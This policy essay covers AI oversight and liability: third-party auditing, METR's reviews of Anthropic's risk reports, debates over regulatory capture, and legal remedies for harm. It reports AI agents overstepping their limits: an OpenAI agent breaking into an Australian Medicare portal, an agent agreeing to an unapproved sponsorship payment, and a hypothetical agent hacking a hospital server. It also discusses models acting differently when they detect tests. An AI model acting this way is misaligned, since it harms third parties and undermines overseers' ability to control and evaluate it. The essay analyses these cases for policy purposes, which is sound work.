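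But the case does not prove that delegation is always a mistake. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A state attorney general's office could not build an equivalent staff for AI. Delegation failed at Boeing because the people with the knowledge had a reason to keep it from the regulator, and the regulator did too little to find out for itself.

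### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Like a developer in Illinois, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated some of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

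Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but remeasurement showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the plants that had not chosen them. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

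Plants under the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator. Honest reports therefore seem to have worked because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Because the trial introduced several changes together, its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of surprise checks and pay for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors compared chimney readings with a legal limit. Under SB 315, even an auditor with no reason to favor the developer could compare the developer's conduct only with the developer's own plan. Gujarat's reforms would therefore help Illinois find out whether companies follow their plans, but they wouldn't improve the plans.

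Random assignment might also be difficult at first, because few people know enough about frontier models to audit them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors and develop methods. Until there are many qualified auditors, a lottery might assign a developer one who doesn't understand its systems.

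### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Ball proposes letting private bodies write the missing standards. A government commission would license several such bodies after checking their expertise and independence from industry. A developer could choose to join one, meet its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for negligence or other civil wrongs over harm caused by a user's misuse of its model. The developer would lose this safe harbour if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

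Suppose a certified developer's model helps a fraudster imitate a bank and empty a pensioner's account. The pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer, even if a careful developer would have blocked the request. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, where victims cannot sue the company whose lines the fraudster used. AI can contribute to almost anything people do, so a developer liable for all misuse might face unlimited claims. Ball also fears that juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, and that lawyers would pursue the richest company rather than the one most at fault.

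The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI model may write the fraudster's script, which a phone company does not do. A developer that runs its own model can often detect and refuse illegal requests, and Ball lists monitoring for them among the tasks a good system should encourage. The general law also would not make developers pay for every misuse, since a claimant still has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

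Ball also observes that only about half of the money paid in injury cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal vaccine programme. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but the proposal does not include one, so the pensioner receives nothing if the fraudster has vanished.

Competition between the private bodies could produce better ways of testing models, but it could also reward the body that demands the least of its clients, much as factories in Gujarat could reward a friendly auditor. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a lax body. This threat is credible when the body has a few small clients, but officials might hesitate if revoking a licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

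Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar system in California in 2025 with a bill called SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, promoted the bill. Under the bill, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. In one version, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

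Ball had suggested such a presumption as a softer alternative to a full safe harbour. The pensioner could still sue, but she would have to persuade a jury that an officially licensed body had been wrong, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. SB 813's presumption could also apply beyond misuse, to injuries that no user intended, whereas Ball would keep developers liable when a model they were running themselves broke out of its test environment and defrauded people. Both schemes would depend heavily on whether the certifier could tell how safe a model was.

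### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. Unlike an Illinois auditor, METR asks whether the company's conclusions are right.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. An auditor checking compliance might have passed the same report, since Anthropic had carried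 out an assessment and published it.

By August, Anthropic had raised one of its estimates of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the new estimate by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any remaining misalignment.

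In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. That reason will weaken as the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

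Auditing is difficult partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and accepts that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. Gujarat's auditors could get an accurate reading by measuring the smoke again, but if a misaligned model behaves well whenever it detects a test, repeating the test will only produce the same reassuring result.

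Limited access also restricted what the reviewers could learn. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate.

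Anthropic treats AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up as an early warning that models might start to improve themselves dangerously fast. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that this had not happened, though with less confidence than before. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

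Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's assessments. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. They were free to share their main conclusions about risk, and they describe the kinds of evidence that were removed. They also warn that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

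METR also depends on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but no state law required them to. From 2028 an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see the documents it needs, but its duty will be to judge whether the developer complied with the law. A developer that expects METR to judge its risks unfavorably can decline to invite it.

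## When developers ask for stricter rules

Anthropic wants the law to require every frontier developer to accept the kind of outside evaluation that Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. A company that proposes a strict rule can profit from it if the rule costs rivals more, even though the company can look public-spirited compared with Ford and Uber, which wanted less regulation of their products.

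### How a strict rule can pay

Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $40 million a year in outside evaluators, security staff and lawyers, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.2 per cent of sales for a large developer with sales of $20 billion, and 10 per cent for a small rival with sales of $400 million. If the rival had been making a profit of $30 million a year, it now loses $10 million a year and eventually closes. If half of its customers then move to the large developer, which keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, the large developer earns another $50 million a year, $10 million more than the law costs it.

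Exempting companies with sales below $500 million would save the rival, and the large developer would be $40 million poorer. But the exemption would create a smaller problem, because the rival might prefer to stay small. At the same profit margin, it would earn $37.5 million just below the threshold, and crossing it would cost $40 million. Its profit would not return to $37.5 million until its sales passed about $1 billion.

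A licence can keep rivals out more completely, because a newcomer without one can't trade at all. New York's taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million each around 2014, which gives some idea of how much their owners valued protection from competitors.

Rules like these often have sincere supporters too. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle (1983) used the example of laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could help politicians more quietly.

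Such an alliance can affect a rule's form without making the rule bad. In 1977 Congress amended the US Clean Air Act so that new coal-fired power stations had to remove a percentage of their sulphur pollution, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. Some stations could have cut their pollution more cheaply by switching. A legislator faced with a similar alliance over AI should ask whether a different rule would protect the public equally well with less harm to competition.

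SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, and Google's amendments in Hawaii would mainly have eased the law for the companies themselves rather than burdened their rivals. Uber, however, did try to keep rivals out when it urged cities to prosecute other ride services. Frontier developers may have more reason than most companies to do the same, since a few months' lead can be worth billions of dollars.

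### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules over time. In 2024 it objected to parts of California's SB 1047 that would have let the state act before a model had caused any harm. After legislators amended it, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It later supported SB 53, which requires disclosure, and Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits.

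By June 2026, Anthropic considered disclosure insufficient. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Each frontier developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as this framework, and should leave subjects such as child safety to the states.

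The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

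Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model without going to court first.

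Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft's provisions on evaluators, at least, are hard to reconcile with that claim. The framework called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards. The draft would also have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

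Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had some reason for that fear, because export controls had forced it to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public in June. Requiring a court order would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also protect a company whose model was dangerous. Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

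On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and instead proposes five principles for legislation. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a two-part newsletter essay, explains what these principles would involve.

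Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it, use it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. An agency could block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

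The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a model helps researchers produce a better model in three months, and the better model helps them produce the next in two. Evaluators who need ten weeks to examine each model would fall behind at the second step. A 90-day wait would give them time to finish before researchers used the new model to build the next one.

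### Sacks's charge and the replies to it

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument that the plan would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models. He said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If testing a model cost $500,000, a company with one model would pay that once, but one that had adapted 40 models for different clients would pay $20 million.

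This objection would be serious if Amodei's plan covered every AI company, but it applies only to those at or near the frontier. The June framework indicates which companies Anthropic would include. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company that adapts models for hospitals would be exempt under those thresholds, however many models it had.

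VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. That warning is fair, but it does not answer Sacks, because a law that dealt with the danger would have to cover some of the small developers whose costs concern him.

Ball also warns that a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. The June framework partly does this by adding a test of company size.

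*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to do so. They don't need it, but Amodei notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead while its rivals kept building on their newest models. In Amodei's view, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

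*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives this reply some theoretical support. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. Suitable safety standards for both act as a commitment device and can make the technology safer and better than it would be without regulation. Weak standards for the specialist alone can make the technology less safe. But the two companies in the model are partners in a supply chain, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so the result does not show that a mandatory wait would work.

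A company in the lead may also want everyone to slow down to protect that lead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is reasonable, but a wait that starts when a company trains a much stronger model would often delay the leader first, while a company further behind could keep catching up. The plan's capability thresholds could help Anthropic more, because a company with a large safety staff would find it easier to show that its safeguards had kept pace.

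Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use safety to resist oversight, by steering regulators towards evaluations and voluntary standards that the industry controls. In September, the leading developers agreed at the White House to police themselves, and their accord is open to that criticism if it takes the place of a law. Anthropic's October draft was open to it too, because it would have replaced three states' safety laws with evaluators who certified themselves. The argument is weaker against the November plan, which would let the government stop a company from training a model.

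### Four checks that don't depend on motives

Legislators can check who a proposed rule would exempt, whether the company proposing it would have to change its own conduct, whether independent experts support it, and whether injured people could still sue. They can't know whether Amodei is sincere, and his sincerity wouldn't guarantee a good rule.

These checks also apply to a proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's plan. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

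Amodei's plan does fairly well on exemptions because it would spare most small companies, but it could burden those just above the threshold. Under the June thresholds, a new developer that spent $1.2 billion on research would be covered even if it had no sales. The $40 million compliance cost from the earlier example would be about 3 per cent of its research budget, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. A long wait for a licensed tester might do more damage, because the developer would have to pay its staff and rent its computers while it waited. OpenAI's limits would affect the most capable models first and let rivals catch up, but Altman and Brockman did not explain who would measure capability.

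A company's conduct shows whether a law it supports would make it do anything new. Google supported chatbot rules that its products already met, so it had little to change. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so those requirements would mostly burden its rivals. The mandatory wait would restrict Anthropic more, because it would last four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has already promised. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic has promised not to use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can still use it.

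Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. These steps could cost it a lot of money, but Amodei calls its voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

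OpenAI too has changed its conduct. It disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, but its proposal would not require it to do so again. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Neither OpenAI nor a rival would face a penalty for ignoring the limits.

Independent experts are especially useful when they can read a draft, and OpenAI's proposal has no statutory text for them to examine. Bullock criticised the October draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Purser objected that it overrode state laws without creating federal rules that could develop over time. The November plan partly addresses these objections by requiring licensed testers, but that does not mean Bullock or Purser supports it. Legislators should also ask who pays the experts. Anthropic's gift to Public First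 Action makes that group's approval less persuasive than approval from someone with no financial tie to the company.

Parekh reports that Amodei does not want compliance to shield AI companies from lawsuits, and that he wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. A developer that passed its tests and completed its waiting period could therefore still have to pay damages if it was careless. The proposal by Altman and Brockman would leave liability unchanged, since it creates no legal duties. OpenAI's blueprint for reverse federalism does not settle what would happen to negligence claims.

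Amodei's five principles are not yet a bill. The bill based on Anthropic's June framework left out the framework's standards for evaluators. Drafters could just as easily include or omit a sentence preserving "liability under state law, including for negligence" in the next draft.

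## Who answers when a misaligned system causes harm

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company has faced no legal penalty for it. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and it read parts of the program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

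OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government's own slowness accounts for nine days of the three-month delay.

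After OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. No charges followed. OpenAI apologised, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

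To convict someone of unauthorised access under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's note, warns that this could be difficult when a model acts on its own. OpenAI described the Medicare break-in as "actions we did not intend". An agent cannot hold intent itself because it is not a legal person, according to Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Prosecutors would have to find the intent in a person or company that had not directed the act. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, which discusses another break-in by OpenAI's systems, identifies the same gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

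To get round this problem, the inquiry recommended considering a new "failure to prevent" offence, and the government accepted this along with the other 17 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the offence as applying when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would then argue about the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Much would depend on who had to prove that the steps were reasonable. Under Australia's similar offence for foreign bribery, in force since 2024, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate.

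Private lawsuits did not fill the gap either. Australians can sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but the agent seems to have taken no personal information, so nobody had an obvious claim. If an agent did the same thing to a hospital's computers, many people might have a claim.

### An accident at a hospital

Suppose a consultancy asks an AI agent to collect waiting times from hospital websites. When one site refuses a request, the agent exploits a flaw in the server to get in. It writes a test file there, which corrupts the hospital's medication schedule. Overnight, 120 patients receive the wrong doses and suffer serious injuries. Their losses are $200,000 each, or $24 million in total. Nobody told the agent to break in, and none of the patients had ever used the agent.

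Suppose also that the developer tested the agent before release and found that it broke into a computer once in every 10,000 tasks of this kind. For $2 million a year, the developer could have made the agent ask before running commands on anyone else's server. The patients don't know about the test results or this safeguard when they fall ill.

Under ordinary negligence law, each patient can sue anyone whose carelessness helped cause the injury. The consultancy gave a harmless instruction and may have done nothing wrong. A claim against the hospital is easier to make if it knew about the flaw and didn't fix it. The case against the developer would rest on the missing safeguard.

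American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If the developer's agents carry out a million such tasks a year, they will break in about 100 times. If one break-in in 100 does as much damage as this one, the expected harm is $24 million a year, so omitting a $2 million safeguard looks careless. But the developer holds the test results and the agent's activity record, and the patients usually have to get past an early motion to dismiss before they see either. If a jury put 70 per cent of the blame on the developer and the rest on the hospital, their shares would be $16.8 million and $7.2 million. If it found nobody careless, the patients would bear the loss.

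*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a complete defence. The patients must still prove carelessness.

**Strict product liability.** American law generally lets bystanders sue the maker of a defective product, so the patients would not need to have been customers. They would first have to persuade the court that an AI agent is a product and not a service. American courts have not settled that question, though Illinois HB 5044 would settle it for chatbots. The patients would then have to prove a defect. Because a claim about design usually requires a reasonable alternative, the trial would again depend on the $2 million safeguard and the developer's records. If the patients won, the developer would pay.

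Under a law like the failed Illinois SB 3444, a developer that had published its safety documents would be liable to the patients only if it had caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. The test results show that the developer knew its agents sometimes broke into computers. Its lawyers would answer that it had judged one failure in 10,000 tasks to be tolerable, which might be careless but not reckless. An internal message that read "fix the break-ins after launch" would help the patients much more, but they would probably need an insider like Harley Copp at Ford to tell them it existed. They could still sue the hospital, though it may have been far less to blame.

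**A disclosure law.** The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would not compensate the patients. If the developer had broken its safety plan or failed to report the accident, the attorney general could seek at most $1 million for a first violation, about 4 per cent of the patients' losses, and the patients would receive none of it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the patients might never read the developer's account of what happened. They could still sue for negligence, but it would still be difficult to prove.

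If the hospital were in Lyon, the revised EU Product Liability Directive would give the patients considerably more help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict and uncapped, and anyone who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm can claim. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it would be hard to argue that an agent that hacks a hospital meets that standard.

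The directive also changes how claimants get evidence. Suppose the hospital's records show a break-in from the developer's computers a few minutes before the medicine schedule changed. That would probably make the claim plausible enough for a court to order the developer to disclose its test results and records of the agent's activity, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the court can also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the developer may rebut that presumption.

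The patients could still lose in countries that keep a defence for defects that no one could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. But this developer would struggle to use that defence, because its own tests had revealed the problem.

| Rule | Who can sue | What they must prove | Who holds the evidence | Who pays if they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Each patient | Carelessness that caused the injury | Mostly the developer | Whoever was careless |
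| Strict product liability | Each patient | The agent is a product, and a defect in it caused the injury | Mostly the developer | The developer |
| Recklessness shield | Each patient | The developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it, and this caused the injury | Almost entirely the developer | The developer |
| State disclosure law | The attorney general | The developer broke its publishing or reporting duties, or its own plan | The developer, apart from what it publishes | The developer pays the state, not the patients |
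| Revised EU directive | Each patient | A defect that caused the injury, with help from presumptions | The developer, but a court can order disclosure | The developer, or its importer or representative in the EU |

The table assumes that the developer had released the agent, but the one that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use. A developer can escape liability under the EU directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. American strict liability likewise applies to those who sell or distribute products. People injured by an internal agent would therefore have to rely mainly on negligence claims, although such agents may have fewer safeguards than those on sale.

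### Foreseeability and causation

The patients don't have to prove that anyone intended to hurt them, so they avoid the problem Australian prosecutors faced, but they do have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Yao argues that this is difficult when an agent plans its own steps, because the user cannot predict those steps and the developer cannot predict how the agent will respond to each new instruction.

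Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely a court describes it. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent might break into a computer to finish a task, though perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a request for waiting times would corrupt a medicine schedule. Anat Lior, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, has argued for the broader description, under which alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is.

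Lior's position has become stronger as incidents have accumulated. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' unwanted activity. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, objected even to calling the Medicare breach misaligned, "because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which led the inquiry, says such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". A developer that releases an agent in 2027 will find it hard to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

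Yao accepts that broad foreseeability can establish a duty of care but points out that it does not divide the blame between user and developer. A case from March 2026 shows why that division matters. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people but had not approved the payment. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

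Yao would settle such disputes with the interaction log, a record of the user's instructions and each step the agent took. In the hospital case, the log would include the request for waiting times, the refusal, the search for a flaw and the break-in. Yao calls the last part of such a sequence "autonomous drift", because the agent changed course without checking with the user, and compares it to an employee's "frolic". An employer usually pays for a crash if a delivery driver makes a small detour, but not if the driver has abandoned the route for private business. By the same reasoning, the consultancy would have a good argument that it had not authorised the break-in, and the patients would bring a product liability claim against the developer.

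The log is useful only if someone kept it and the patients know to ask for it. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which had searched its own records. A hospital that finds a corrupted schedule might blame a software fault or a human hacker, and patients who don't know that an AI agent was involved can't sue its developer.

Even a complete log may not prove causation, because the patients must show what would have happened if the developer had been careful. Courts usually ask whether a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The patients can meet that test if the missing safeguard stops 80 per cent of break-ins, but probably not if it stops only 40 per cent. Victims of any other break-in would probably fail for the same reason, and the developer would then owe nothing for leaving out a safeguard that would have prevented 40 of every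 100 break-ins.

Reproducing the accident would be difficult. If a system breaks in once per 10,000 tasks, an expert who ran the same task 1,000 times would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a break-in. The developer could then show the jury 1,000 harmless runs. An expert could reproduce a Pinto's failure far more reliably by dropping its fuel tank onto the same bolt.

### How a risk report could help either side

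A published risk report can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the developer had written that its agents occasionally bypassed access controls but that the risk of serious harm was low. The patients could use the statement about access controls to prove that the developer foresaw break-ins, and even that it had the knowledge required for recklessness. If the report described a safeguard that the developer had tested but not used, it would also help them prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

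The developer could use the same report to show that it had looked for the danger, measured it and reached an honest conclusion. That would be a strong defence against a charge of recklessness but a weaker one against negligence, because a sincere judgement can still be careless. It would be weaker still if an outside evaluator had told the developer that its evidence did not support the conclusion, as METR told Anthropic. A warning in the report might inform the consultancy, but it would not help patients who could not keep the agent out of the hospital.

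Candid reports help claimants, so a company's lawyers may want them to be vague. The Australian inquiry recognised a similar problem with incident reports and recommended exploring legal protection for developers that disclose incidents. Its model was the "limited use" rules that restrict what officials may do with information about cyberattacks. Such protection might have persuaded OpenAI to write to Canberra in August. But if it also kept the information out of private lawsuits, the patients would lose some of their best evidence.

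### Whether general law is enough

Dickinson thinks courts can handle such cases without special AI statutes. In his view, legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, and rules written for one version soon become obsolete. Judges can instead adapt old principles to the facts of each case as it arises.

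The hospital case supports much of this. The patients have a negligence claim even if no legislature has mentioned AI agents. A statute written for chatbots that answer one question at a time could easily have failed to cover a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Yao, who is more worried about gaps in the law, also thinks existing doctrines are mostly adequate, provided courts can see the logs.

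Dickinson could fairly say that the Medicare breach illustrates his point about narrow statutes. Although he counts criminal penalties among the general tools already available, the offence that fitted the breach so badly was a special rule for computers, written with human hackers in mind. That doesn't mean Australia should leave the offence as it is, because judges can't extend a crime that requires intent to a company that had none.

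His argument is weaker on how claimants would get evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* relies on judges to refine the law case by case, but they can do that only if injured people discover what happened, find lawyers who will take the risk, and refuse to settle. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that opaque systems and long supply chains put claimants at a persistent disadvantage under both negligence and strict liability. Grimshaw's lawyers could examine the car, but the patients would need the developer's records even to learn how the agent had behaved.

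The problem is harder when the parties are in different countries. If the hospital were in Manila and the developer in San Francisco, the patients might first have to fight over which country's courts should hear the case and which country's law applied. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* cites an Australian mayor who considered suing over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been involved in a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but even this simple complaint raised questions about jurisdiction and about who was responsible for the statement. The paper also describes a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model anyone can download. Patients who followed its bad advice could probably sue the local company, but whether the American developer would owe them anything is unsettled.

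Dickinson is therefore persuasive about the duty developers owe, but much less persuasive about whether injured people can enforce it. The revised EU directive suggests that legislators can improve enforcement without the narrow drafting he fears. It covers lawnmowers and medicines as well as AI, and its disclosure rules help anyone whose injury involves a complicated product.

### The withdrawn directive and the House draft

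The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and claims for losses that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output.

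In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal would not affect the patients in Lyon, who could rely on the product directive, but it would affect their hospital. The directive compensates only natural persons, so if the hospital spent 3 million euros rebuilding its records, it would have to prove negligence under French law to recover the money, without the presumption that the Commission had proposed. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system would face the same burden of proof, because the product directive does not cover discrimination.

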